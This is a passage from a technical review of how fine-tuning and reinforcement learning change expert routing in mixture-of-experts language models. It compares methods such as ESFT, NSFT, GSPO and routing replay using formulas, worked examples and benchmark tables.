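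| Model | Original (%) | Routing steering (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | RA-MoE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 26.9 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 31.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 42.3 | 42.4 | 52.1 | 54.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 46.1 | 46.4 | 48.7 | 51.4 |

RA-MoE beat ordinary fine-tuning in 53 of 54 combinations of model, task and language and tied in the other, with an average gain of 2.4 points. The reported error margins come from repeating the evaluation, not the training, so they may understate the uncertainty of any single result. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent advantage.

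### Did the change in routing cause the gain?

RA-MoE changed routing as intended. In Qwen1.5-MoE, it brought the middle-layer routing of Arabic, Bengali and Chinese much closer to that of English, while ordinary fine-tuning brought it only modestly closer. But the penalty also updates the experts' weights, which can improve their outputs directly, and it gives the model information from successful English answers that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't use.

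Ablation tests show that the penalty's benefit depends on which layers and training examples it is applied to. On mathematics in Bengali, Arabic and Spanish, Qwen1.5-MoE averaged 45.6% without the penalty and 48.7% with it. Applying the penalty to every layer instead of the middle ones gave 46.0%, and applying it to all training examples gave 47.0%. These tests don't separate the two explanations, because each variant changes both the routing and the signal that reaches the experts' weights.

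Routing steering, which changes only the routing, raised average accuracy by just 0.1 to 0.3 points. This suggests that better routing helps little without matching changes in the weights, although steering is a cruder intervention than RA-MoE's.

The extra training signal as a whole explains the gain, but it is unknown how much of its effect depends on tokens reaching different experts. One control would be to train the model to match the hidden states of the English answers instead of their routing. Another would be to run the RA-MoE model with the expert selections of the ordinary fine-tuned model. If the gain remained, changed routing would not be its main cause.

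Deng and colleagues argue that models already use similar routes for the same task in different languages. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, English, Chinese and Spanish had about five of eight mathematics experts in common per layer. Within English, mathematics and general knowledge had about one expert in common, no more than expected by chance. Some of the experts shared across languages may respond to notation rather than the task, because worked answers in mathematics contain much the same digits and equations in every language. Shared tokens also predicted similar routing in OLMoE.

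### Which kinds of adaptation merge expert roles?

Training on a mix of English and one new language makes the two languages use experts more similarly. The Hebrew and Japanese results show this across two architectures, and the within-layer comparison for Nemotron supports it. RA-MoE increases the similarity further because its loss directly rewards it. Balanced training on many languages spreads each language over more experts but also sharpens the differences between languages in the last layers.

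There is less evidence on domains. Chu and colleagues and Thérien and colleagues measured how expert selection and balance changed, but not whether experts became more specific to code or mathematics. Developers can also separate domains by design. *LEGO* (2026) adds new experts, steers tokens from a new domain towards them, and limits changes to the existing experts' weights.

All of these results concern which tokens reach an expert. An expert that receives Hebrew and English equally often may perform the same operation on both or use separate neurons for each. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to compare the expert's activations and outputs on matching Hebrew and English text, before and after adaptation.

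## Does training only the experts a task uses keep routing in place?

Training just the experts a task uses keeps routing only partly in place. Expert-specialised fine-tuning (ESFT) trains the few experts that a task uses most and freezes everything else, including the routers. But training changes the computation inside those experts, which changes the hidden states that later routers score, so tokens can still move to different experts. No published study appears to have measured how many do.

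### How ESFT chooses experts

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last*, developed ESFT at DeepSeek. They first run a random sample of the task's training data through the model. The sample consists of 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens, about 131,000 tokens in all. They then score every routed expert in each layer, using one of two formulas. ESFT-Gate takes the expert's average gate value:

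$$g_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_{i,t}$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the sample, and *g<sub>i,t</sub>* is the weight the router gives expert *i* on token *t*, or zero if it didn't select that expert. ESFT-Token ignores the size of the weight and takes the expert's share of selections:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\,i \in S_t\,]$$

The bracket is 1 if expert *i* is in *S<sub>t</sub>*, the set of experts selected for token *t*, and 0 otherwise. *K* is the number of experts per token. In each layer, ESFT takes experts from the top of the ranking until their scores add up to a threshold *p*. Wang, Chen and colleagues set *p* to 0.1 for ESFT-Gate and 0.2 for ESFT-Token.

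Suppose a layer has four experts, the router selects the top two for each token, and the sample is one sequence of five tokens. The table shows the router's weights for each token, followed by the two scores.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Token 4 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 |
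| Token 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Average gate value | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Share of selections | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

With a threshold of 0.35, ESFT-Token trains only expert B, whose share is 0.40. ESFT-Gate starts with A, which has large weights on the two tokens it receives, then adds B, which brings the total to 0.44. The average gate values sum to 0.67 because the layer doesn't rescale the weights. The same threshold can therefore select more experts under ESFT-Gate.

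During training, the router can still send tokens to any expert, but only the selected experts' weights change.

### Does each task have its own experts?

Wang, Chen and colleagues studied DeepSeek-V2-Lite on six tasks: mathematics, code, turning requests to home appliances into structured commands, summarising customer service calls, predicting legal judgments, and translating Cherokee into English. They listed the top six experts in every layer for two separate samples of each task. Two samples of the same task shared nearly all six experts, while samples of different tasks shared almost none.

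This is hard to reconcile with Lee and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses its experts almost equally and that this usage changes little between mathematics and code. One possible reason is that a list of the top six experts doesn't show how much more they are used than the others, so small but consistent differences could produce completely separate lists.

The number of experts that ESFT trains shows the concentration better. If a layer used its 64 routed experts equally, ESFT-Token would need 13 to reach its 20% threshold. *ExpertWeave* (Shi, Sadri and colleagues, 2025) reports the number of trained experts in ten ESFT models. The ESFT-Token models averaged from 3.9 per layer for translation to 7.1 for the appliance requests. The mathematics model averaged 6.1, so each trained expert received about twice an even share of the selections. About 80% of selections still go to other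 experts.

In most layers and tasks, ESFT trained 5–15% of the experts. It needed the fewest in the middle layers, where routing was most concentrated.

### How well ESFT learns and what it preserves

Wang, Chen and colleagues started from a version of DeepSeek-V2-Lite whose general post-training had excluded mathematics and code. They trained a separate model for each task, for up to 500 steps, on equal parts task data and general data. The table gives average scores over eight tests of the target tasks and seven tests of general ability.

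| Method | Target tasks | General ability | Trained weights (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.6 | 62.4 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.0 | 58.8 | 28.6 |
| LoRA | 44.9 | 59.1 | – |
| ESFT-Gate | 50.2 | 60.6 | 3.2 |
| ESFT-Token | 49.4 | 61.5 | 2.6 |

ESFT-Gate came within 0.8 points of full fine-tuning on the target tasks and lost half as much general ability. The LoRA baseline used a rank of only 8, but ESFT also beat LoRA on mathematics at every LoRA rank up to 512. Most of the gain came from unfamiliar tasks. For example, ESFT-Gate raised accuracy on appliance requests from 16.8 to 78.6, while its average over two coding tests fell slightly.

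The general data in the training mix helped LoRA most and did not help ESFT. Without it, ESFT-Token scored 62.3 on general ability, almost the same as before training, while full fine-tuning scored 58.5.

Most of the gain did not depend on choosing the right experts. When Wang, Chen and colleagues trained the same number of randomly chosen experts, the target average was 4.4 points lower than with ESFT-Gate's choices and 2.8 points lower than with ESFT-Token's. Random experts still delivered about three-quarters or more of the gain and beat LoRA. Over half of each drop came from Cherokee translation. With random experts in place of ESFT-Gate's choices, the translation score was 14.8, compared with 14.5 before any training.

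Training the shared experts, attention layers and routers along with the selected experts raised ESFT-Token's target average from 49.4 to 50.8 and lowered its general average from 61.5 to 60.3. Because all these parts changed at once, the comparison can't show how much the routers contributed.

### What the frozen router guarantees

ESFT guarantees unchanged routing only in the first MoE layer. Everything before that layer's router is frozen, so the router selects the same experts for the same text as it did before training, apart from rounding differences. From the second MoE layer on, the hidden states include the outputs of trained experts, so the selection can change.

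Routing may drift only slightly, because under ESFT-Token the trained experts receive only about 20% of expert selections on task text. For each token, that is an average of 1.2 of the six selections made in each layer. But the model has 26 MoE layers, so nearly every token will pass through some trained experts.

Wang, Chen and colleagues did not measure routing after training. The closest evidence is the earlier experiment with frozen routers in Mixtral and OLMoE, where training only the experts changed utilisation less than training only the attention layers did. This suggests modest drift under ESFT, but the experiment applied low-rank corrections to every expert, whereas ESFT fully retrains a few. Researchers could settle the question by running the starting model and an ESFT model on the same text and measuring top-*k* overlap in each layer. The ten models that Shi and colleagues used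 would be enough for a first answer.

### Do the chosen experts stay the relevant ones?

ESFT chooses its experts once, before training. If routing then drifts, tokens from the task could move to frozen experts, and the original choice would become outdated.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *HELLoRA*. They attach LoRA adapters only to the most frequently selected experts in each layer, which they call "hot". To identify the hot experts, they train briefly on 10% of the task data and count how often each expert is selected. In OLMoE, with eight hot experts in each of 16 layers, this short run identified 112 of the 128 experts that a run on the full dataset identified. A run on half the data identified only two more.

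With half the dataset, sampling error should be very small. The remaining differences may come from routing that changed during training, or from experts nearly tied for eighth place. The test doesn't separate these causes, because the full run's counts combine early and late training. It also gives little evidence about frozen routers, since HELLoRA puts adapters on the routers and attention layers as well.

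HELLoRA's main comparison is with LoRA adapters on every expert. On GSM8K, OLMoE scored 29.5% with HELLoRA and 26.4% with ordinary LoRA, which trained about six times as many parameters. The gains for Mixtral and a DeepSeek model were 0.55 and 0.39 points, smaller than the spread between training runs. Wei and colleagues also tried different placements in OLMoE:

| Experts with adapters | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
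|---|---|
| Eight least-used in each layer | 25.88 |
| All | 26.37 |
| Eight at random in each layer | 27.12 |
| Most-used over the whole model | 28.51 |
| Eight most-used in each layer | 29.49 |

All of these versions also had adapters on the attention layers and routers. When Wei and colleagues removed those and adapted only the hot experts, as ESFT does, accuracy fell to 26.46%, about the same as ordinary LoRA. The advantage over ordinary LoRA on this task therefore depended on training other parts of the model as well as the experts.

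### Updating the choice during training

A fixed choice of experts works less well when one model has to learn several tasks. In *Dynamic Expert Specialization*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-V2-Lite on all six of ESFT's tasks together. ESFT-Gate averaged 47.7 on the target tasks, compared with 50.2 for separate models.

Their method, DES-MoE, keeps updating its record of which experts each domain uses. An expert belongs to a domain if the router selects it at least 60% as often as the domain's busiest expert. Training then has three phases:

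- **First 20% of training:** the router and the non-expert layers train while the method records which experts each domain uses.
- **Next 50%:** the router continues to train, along with the experts that belong to the domain of the current batch.
- **Last 30%:** the router is frozen, and only the domain's experts train.

DES-MoE therefore lets routing change before it freezes the router. It replaces the original router with a small two-layer network and trains that network with a weighted sum of two losses:

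$$L_{\text{router}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{KD}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{task}}$$

*L*<sub>KD</sub> is the KL divergence from the original router's probabilities, *L*<sub>task</sub> is the ordinary task loss, and *α* is the fraction of training completed. The weight on *L*<sub>KD</sub> falls from 1 to 0.3 by the time the router freezes.

| Trained on six tasks together | Target tasks | General ability |
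|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 46.6 | 55.5 |
| LoRA | 43.9 | 56.7 |
| ESFT-Gate | 47.7 | 59.0 |
| DES-MoE | 51.6 | 62.4 |

DES-MoE kept the starting model's general score of 62.4 and slightly exceeded the average target-task score of six separately fine-tuned models. Selecting experts by domain contributed more to these results than the new router did. Removing the selection lowered the target-task score by 4.3 points and the general score by 6.8, while removing the router lowered them by 2.7 and 2.6. Without the selection, the overlap between the experts used for law and for code also rose from 0.18 to 0.47.

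In an ablation, Li and colleagues added the trainable router to ESFT but kept ESFT's original choice of experts. The target average fell by 0.4 points and the general average by 1.3, and they report 37% more routing errors. These results would be expected if the choice had gone out of date, with the router sending task tokens to experts that couldn't learn from them. The score changes are small, though, and the original choice should stay relevant for longer with ESFT's own routers, which are frozen.

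### Rarely used experts

ESFT assumes that experts a task seldom uses can stay as they are. He, Ding and colleagues (2026) challenge this in *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*. When they deleted the least-used quarter of the experts from two models, the average mathematics score fell from 77.9 to 64.5 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and from 79.7 to 69.4 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite.

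The result shows that the model needs its rarely used experts, but not that fine-tuning has to change them. ESFT freezes these experts instead of deleting them, so the router can still select them.

ExpertCondenser, an alternative from He and colleagues, makes two experts in each layer process every token, though the router still sets their weights for each token. These two experts learn from every example and are meant to collect information that would otherwise be scattered across rarely used experts. The method uses a selection bias to push experts that matter less for the task towards inactivity, and it has no load-balancing loss.

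After training on a set of mathematics problems, the models had these average scores on seven tests:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | ESFT | ExpertCondenser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 56.4 | 56.2 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 65.3 | 66.0 | 73.1 |
| OLMoE | 65.2 | 65.5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.1 | 79.4 | 81.7 |

He and colleagues describe ESFT as training the router the way ordinary fine-tuning does. The original method does not do this, so their ESFT scores may not represent it. In their tests, ESFT did little to protect other abilities. After OLMoE was trained on commonsense questions, its mathematics average fell from 17.8 to 11.7 with ESFT and to 11.3 with ordinary fine-tuning.

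He and colleagues also compared each layer's routing and output with the base model's. Ordinary fine-tuning changed the router's probabilities substantially. ExpertCondenser barely changed them but changed the layers' outputs more. They conclude that their method adapts the experts and leaves routing largely intact.

But tokens can change experts even when the router's probabilities stay similar. Qwen1.5-MoE selects four experts per token, and ExpertCondenser fixes two of them in advance, whatever the router's scores. The selection bias changes the choice further, and He and colleagues acknowledge that it produces a substantially different ranking of experts, especially in later layers. A divergence computed from the router's probabilities without that bias would miss these changes. Sending a token through different experts also changes the layer's output directly, so the larger output change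 can't all be attributed to retrained weights.

### Training parts of experts

Even an expert that a task uses heavily may contain many neurons that hardly respond to it. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Experts to Sub-Experts*, therefore select small groups of neurons instead of whole experts. Their method, NSFT, scores neuron *m* in expert *e* as

$$S_{e,m} = R_e \, \hat{M}_{e,m}$$

*R<sub>e</sub>* is the expert's share of the layer's selections, and *M̂<sub>e,m</sub>* is the neuron's share of the total activation inside that expert. If an expert receives 5% of selections and a neuron accounts for 1% of its activation, the neuron scores 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. NSFT adds up the scores within each group of neighbouring neurons. Like ESFT, it then selects from the top of the ranking until the combined score reaches a threshold.

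Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE separately on six subjects, including medicine, code and questions about tables.

| Method | Parameters trained (%) | Target subjects | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 36.4 | 47.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100 | 49.9 | 36.0 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 9.0 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| ESFT | 6.5 | 43.4 | 46.2 |
| NSFT | 5.7 | 46.6 | 46.0 |

NSFT gained 3.2 points over ESFT on the target subjects with slightly fewer trained parameters. Some of that gain may come from its higher learning rate, which NSFT raises by up to five times to compensate for training only part of an expert. Tan and colleagues found that this scaling alone improved results in most languages in their medical test.

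ESFT also trailed full fine-tuning by 6.5 points here, much more than the 0.8 to 1.6 points in the original study. On table questions with another model, Ling-mini-2.0, ESFT scored 17.7, below the model's 19.8 before fine-tuning, while NSFT scored 34.4. ESFT's close match with full fine-tuning therefore may not extend far beyond DeepSeek-V2-Lite and the original tasks.

NSFT can also re-estimate which neuron groups matter during training and give the important ones larger updates. Refreshing the estimates every five steps improved scores in all three subjects tested, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. The important parts of an expert may change during training. But Tan and colleagues point out that the optimiser largely cancels any fixed scaling of the updates, so refreshed estimates might help even if the same neurons stayed important throughout.

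### The same expert with different weights

In Shi and colleagues' ExpertWeave, an expert can keep its place in the routing while its computation changes. The system runs several ESFT models from one shared base model. For each token, the shared router picks experts by their base-model numbers. A lookup table then sends the token to the task's own trained copy of each expert, if there is one. If the router picks expert 12 for a token in a mathematics request and a token in a legal request, different weights may process the two tokens.

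After training, a label can therefore still describe which tokens an expert receives but no longer describe what the expert does with them. This is likely for the labels that matter most to the task, because ESFT retrains the experts that the task uses most. In the mathematics model, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that the most trained experts handled mainly numerals. The label "receives numerals" could remain accurate after training, but a description of what the expert does with numerals would need to be tested again.

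A frozen expert, by contrast, still turns any given hidden state into the same output, so a correct description of what it computes remains correct. But it may receive different tokens, or the same tokens with different hidden states.

Researchers could measure how much training changes an expert by passing saved hidden states from the base model through the old and new versions of the expert and comparing the outputs. This would separate changes in the expert from changes in routing. With NSFT, they would also need to compare individual neurons, because one expert can contain both trained and frozen neurons.

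## How does reinforcement learning change routing?

A single reinforcement learning update can change about 10% of the experts a model selects for the same text. It is much less clear how far a full training run moves routing from the base model. Most papers on the subject are about why training becomes unstable, so they measure how routing changes between successive updates or differs between software packages, not how much it changes in total.

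In each round of training, generation software runs the model to produce several answers to every question, and a scoring procedure rewards the good ones. Separate training software then processes the saved answers and updates the weights. Developers often split a batch of answers into mini-batches and update the weights after each one, so by the second mini-batch the weights differ from those that generated the answers.

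An update can change routing, and routing can also differ between the two software packages even when the weights are identical. Total drift is the difference in routing between the base model and the finished model when both process the same text in the same software.

### How a changed expert disturbs an update

Researchers call the model that wrote the answers the old policy, and the partly updated model the current policy. For each token *y<sub>t</sub>* of an answer to question *x*, training compares the probabilities that the two give it:

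$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here *π<sub>θ</sub>* is the current policy, *π*<sub>old</sub> is the old one, and *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the answer up to that token. The ratio determines how much the token counts in the update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, makes the tokens of an answer more likely if the answer scored above the average for its question, and less likely if it scored below. It also clips the ratio, for example at 0.8 and 1.27, to prevent large updates.

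Suppose the old policy gave the token "7" a probability of 0.50. If an update raises this to 0.52 and the experts stay the same, the ratio is 1.04. If the update also replaces an expert in one layer with another that had nearly the same router score, the probability might jump to 0.70 and the ratio to 1.40. When the token is in an above-average answer, this ratio exceeds GRPO's upper limit and the token drops out of the update. The upper limit doesn't apply to below-average answers, so there the token's contribution is multiplied by 1.4.

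Large ratios also make the method's correction less accurate. The reward applies to the whole answer, so the exact correction is the product of all its token ratios. That product varies too much to be usable, so training adds up a separate term for each token instead. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show that this approximation works only when the ratios are close to 1. For two tokens with ratios of 1.01, the approximation gives 1.02 and the exact product is 1.0201, but with ratios of 1.40, the approximation gives 1.80 and the exact product is 1.96.

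### How many experts change after one update?

In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team trained the 48-layer Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base with GRPO. After each update, roughly 10% of the experts that the new policy activated for the same answer differed from those under the old policy, or about 0.8 of the eight experts active in each layer. The team reports that these changes are more prominent in deeper models.

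*PR²* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed breakdown for the same base model, at the final step of a GRPO run with two updates per batch. It compares the two policies' expert selections for each token in each layer. All eight experts matched in 76.9% of cases, one differed in 19.6%, and two or more differed in 3.5%. If exactly two differed in that last group, the update changed about 3.3% of selected experts, a third of the Qwen team's figure.

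The stage of training may explain part of the gap. In *Towards Stable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Experts*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the share of tokens with unchanged routing between successive policies rose steadily during their run, so measured routing change should be lower at the final step than earlier. The learning rate and the data could matter too.

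### Averaging over the whole answer

Zheng, Liu and colleagues' remedy, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), gives every token in an answer the same ratio:

$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|}$$

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens, so *s* is the geometric mean of the token ratios. If one token in a 1,000-token answer has a ratio of 1.40 and the rest have a ratio of 1, *s* is only 1.0003. A changed expert can no longer make one token count far more than the others.

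*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) argues that the average stays stable even if 10% of tokens switch experts. That is true only if the resulting changes in token ratios mostly cancel out. If the ratios of 100 tokens in the example all rose to 1.40, *s* would be 1.034. GSPO's limits were 0.9997 and 1.0004, so clipping would remove the whole answer from the update if it scored above average.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues report that GSPO discarded, through clipping, about 100 times as large a share of tokens as GRPO did, yet learned faster from the same amount of computing. It also trained stably without the control over routing that GRPO needed. The Qwen team later used GSPO for its Qwen3 models. GSPO makes training less sensitive to routing changes but doesn't prevent them.

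### When two packages disagree

The generation and training software can select different experts even before any update. In the earlier comparison of the two packages on Qwen3-30B-A3B, about 10% of routers made a different selection. A router counted as different even if only one of its eight selected experts differed, so this figure does not measure the same thing as the Qwen team's 10%.

Ma and colleagues also measured how this mismatch affects the probabilities of the tokens in the saved answers. The KL divergence between the two packages was 0.00154 for the MoE model and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, a dense model. Tokens whose probabilities differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE model.

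If *μ*<sub>old</sub> is the probability from the generation software, the full ratio has two parts:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

The fraction *π*<sub>old</sub>/*μ*<sub>old</sub> measures the mismatch between the training and generation software, and *π<sub>θ</sub>*/*π*<sub>old</sub> measures the effect of the updates. Suppose the generation software gave a token a probability of 0.50, the training software gives it 0.45 with the same weights, and an update raises that to 0.54. The mismatch is 0.9, the effect of the update is 1.2, and the full ratio is their product, 1.08. Routing a token to different experts can change either fraction. One common correction, truncated importance sampling (TIS), multiplies a token's contribution by the mismatch, up to a cap such as 2.

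### Replaying recorded routes

Routing replay removes the effect of changed experts by forcing training to use a recorded selection. It has four steps:

1. The old policy processes the answer, and the software saves the experts selected for each token in each layer.
2. During training, the current router scores all the experts as usual, but the layer runs the saved ones.
3. The layer weights those experts by the current scores.
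4. The training software computes the probability ratio and the gradients through the saved experts, and updates the weights.

If *S* is the saved set and *z* the current scores, the weight of expert *i* in *S* is

$$g_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}}$$

In the earlier four-expert layer, the scores were 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, so the old policy selected experts 1 and 2. Suppose an update changes the scores to 2.0, 0.9, 1.1 and −1.0. The current router would select experts 1 and 3, but replay runs experts 1 and 2, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The router still learns from the token, because the weights depend on its current scores.

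Developers can save the route from either package. Zheng, Lin and colleagues call the two versions R2 and R3.

| | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the saved route | Old policy in the training software | Old policy in the generation software |
| Removes routing changes caused by updates | Yes | Yes |
| Removes routing mismatch between packages | No | Yes |
| Can change the experts used in the first mini-batch | No | Yes |

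If developers make only one update per batch, R2 has no effect because the old and current policies are the same when the update begins. R3 still has an effect because the inference and training packages can route the same token to different experts.

### Which experts lose gradients?

A token trains only the experts that process it, so in the example neither expert 3 nor its score gets a gradient, although the current router would have selected that expert. Expert 2 is trained instead, even though the current model would no longer use it. Jin and colleagues prove that an expert and its score get no gradient from a token when the current router selects the expert but the saved route leaves it out. The missing gradient affects one token in one layer, and the expert can still learn from other tokens.

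R2 withholds gradients from experts that the router newly selects because of updates from earlier mini-batches. The first mini-batch has no such experts, but their number can grow with each update. R3 also withholds gradients from experts that only the training software selects, starting with the first mini-batch.

Replay therefore makes the ratios more stable but trains the model with experts it might not select on its own, whereas the finished model routes freely. Zheng, Lin and colleagues describe this as a bias in the training objective and conclude that only experiments can show whether the stability is worth the bias.

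### Does replay help?

Ma and colleagues, who introduced R3, found large gains. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics for up to 180 steps, starting from either the base model or a version they had fine-tuned on instructions. The table shows the best average score on four tests and, in brackets, the step at which training collapsed.

| Starting model and updates per batch | GRPO | GRPO with TIS | GRPO with R3 |
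|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, one | 62.2 (60) | 66.2 (105) | 71.8 |
| Base, one | 61.7 (105) | 69.2 | 70.7 |
| Instruction-tuned, eight | 48.8 (120) | – | 68.1 |

In the run that collapsed at step 60, the packages' token probabilities eventually differed by more than a factor of two on over 10% of tokens. With R3, that share stayed below 0.01%. R3 also cut the KL divergence between the packages from 0.0015 to 0.00075, near the dense model's level, and slowed training by only about 3%. In a separate test on software engineering tasks, it raised the score from 31.8 to 38.6.

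Zheng, Lin and colleagues got a different result with one update per batch. A simple method whose loss corrected for the mismatch did best. Adding R3 did not improve it, and training with R3 but without the correction still collapsed quickly. They suggest that Ma and colleagues' runs were too short to reveal the problem. Their test was also harsher, because they generated answers at 8-bit precision and trained at 16-bit, which increases the mismatch.

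With several updates per batch, they found both replay and clipping necessary for stable training. R2 did better than R3 at two updates per batch but worse at four and eight, where it eventually became unstable. They think R3's bias outweighs its benefit only while the saved answers are fresh.

Training software now includes both versions. *Router Replay (R2/R3)*, a documentation page for the training framework SWIFT, describes replay as complementary to loss corrections, because replay removes a source of the mismatch instead of reweighting its effects. The evidence for combining replay with loss corrections is mixed. When Ma and colleagues added TIS to R3 with one update per batch, the average score fell by about 1.6 points in both comparisons.

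### Giving less weight to shifted routes

Zhang, Wu and colleagues let the router select freely and reduce the influence of answers whose routing has moved. Their method, router-shift policy optimisation (RSPO), calculates a factor for each token:

$$\gamma_t = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{LK}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\ln r_{l,k} - \ln r^{\text{old}}_{l,k}\right|\right)$$

The sum covers the *K* experts that the old policy selected in each of *L* layers, and *r* is the router's probability for an expert. If those probabilities change by 10% on average, *γ* is about 0.9. A minimum value keeps *γ* from shrinking too far. Minimums of 0.5 and 0.8 worked about equally well, but a minimum of 0.2 slowed learning.

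RSPO multiplies each token's ratio by *γ*, then takes the geometric mean over the answer. The RSPO paper describes this as giving less weight to the tokens with the most drift. But in an above-average answer, the formula reduces the weight of all unclipped tokens equally, because it combines the factors before the gradient reaches any token.

Before reinforcement learning, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 74.2 on five mathematics tests. After training with two updates per batch, it averaged 71.5 with GRPO, 76.4 with GSPO and 77.1 with RSPO. Another method, which also uses a geometric mean but lacks RSPO's router factor, scored 76.4 too. The factor therefore seems to add about 0.7 points, which is a small gain given that each method was trained only once.

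In a small model with 385 million parameters that selects one expert per token, three stricter controls failed to make training stable enough: freezing the router, copying the old router's scores and replaying the old selections. Replay worked in much larger models that select eight experts, so this result may not apply to them.

### Predicting the next route

Dong and colleagues address the problem that a saved route becomes outdated during the later mini-batches. Their method, predictive routing replay (PR²), adds a small matrix *W<sub>p</sub>* to each router and uses it when the old policy records its route:

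$$\hat S = \text{Top-}k(z_{\text{old}} + W_p h_{\text{old}})$$

Here *h*<sub>old</sub> is the hidden state and *z*<sub>old</sub> is the router's usual scores. The matrix starts at zero. After the first mini-batch of each round, training adjusts the matrix so that the corrected scores match the updated router's probabilities, and the new correction applies to the next batch of answers. In the four-expert example, with a correction of −0.1 for expert 2 and +0.6 for expert 3, the saved experts would be 1 and 3, which the updated router prefers. Training then replays these experts and computes their weights from the current router's uncorrected scores.

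The table shows average scores on four competition mathematics tests after training Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

| Updates per batch | GRPO | GSPO | GRPO with R2 | GRPO with PR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 34.7 | 35.8 | 37.6 | 46.8 |
| Four | 30.6 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 46.2 |
| Eight | 30.3 | 33.2 | 33.7 | 41.9 |

The gains over R2 were much smaller in other models, at 1.2 to 3.4 points for Moonlight and 0.2 to 0.8 for OLMoE.

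PR² also kept the saved routes closer to the current ones. At the end of training, all eight experts matched in 91–92% of cases, compared with 88.8% for R2 and 76.9% for GRPO without replay. The difference of about three points from R2 seems too small to explain a nine-point gain in accuracy. The correction also changes which experts the old policy uses when it records a route, and that may have separately improved accuracy.

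The rise from 76.9% to 88.8% could have happened even if R2 didn't make the router itself more stable. When the model routes freely, a switch in one layer can cause further switches in later layers. Replay prevents this because the saved experts produce the hidden states that later routers score.

### Dropping the answers with the most mismatch

Router Drift Control (RDC), from Jin and colleagues, removes answers rather than changing routing. For each answer, it calculates how often each expert was selected in the generation software and how often the current policy selects it in the training software. The answer's score is the total variation distance between the two in each layer, averaged over layers. RDC drops the 8% of answers with the highest scores among those of similar length. Like other utilisation measures, this score doesn't detect routing changes that cancel out across tokens.

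Jin and colleagues trained the post-trained version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and combined RDC with TIS. The table shows the model's average accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations. In the asynchronous setting, generation and training run at the same time, so an older version of the model may have written the answers.

| Setting | GRPO | GRPO with R3 | GRPO with TIS | GRPO with TIS and RDC |
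|---|---|---|---|---|
| One update per batch | 71.5 | 70.2 | 75.7 | 75.5 |
| Sixteen updates per batch | 46.7 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 72.1 |
| Asynchronous | 57.1 | 60.9 | 59.9 | 65.4 |

With one update per batch, adding RDC to TIS made almost no difference on these examinations but raised accuracy on a set of logic puzzles from 66.1% to 73.9%. RDC did help on the examinations when the answers were more outdated. In asynchronous training, it scored 5.5 points higher than TIS and 4.5 higher than R3, though R3 did slightly better on the logic puzzles. R3's result with one update per batch also supports Zheng, Lin and colleagues' finding that replay adds little in that setting.

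These are the best scores reached during each run, which favours methods whose scores fluctuate. A control that drops a random 8% of answers would show how much of the gain depends on the drift score.

### Total drift after a full run

Total drift can't be calculated from either the change per update or the mismatch between packages. Suppose every update replaces 10% of the selected experts. If the replacements were random, only about 35% of the original selections would never be replaced during ten updates. But if the same closely matched experts kept swapping back and forth, total drift could still be about 10% after a thousand updates.

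No published study appears to report how much a base model's top-*k* expert choices overlap before and after a full reinforcement learning run. The closest evidence on expert use comes from *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026), which compared Qwen3-30B-A3B before and after several kinds of training. On mathematics tests, every trained version concentrated its routing on fewer experts than the starting model did. Reinforcement learning produced the most uneven use, and the router never selected some experts. Qwen3's reasoning version also used its experts less evenly than the instruct version did on most test sets.

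These figures measure expert utilisation, not how many tokens changed experts. If each version of the model generated its own answers, some of the difference in utilisation may also come from differences in the text.

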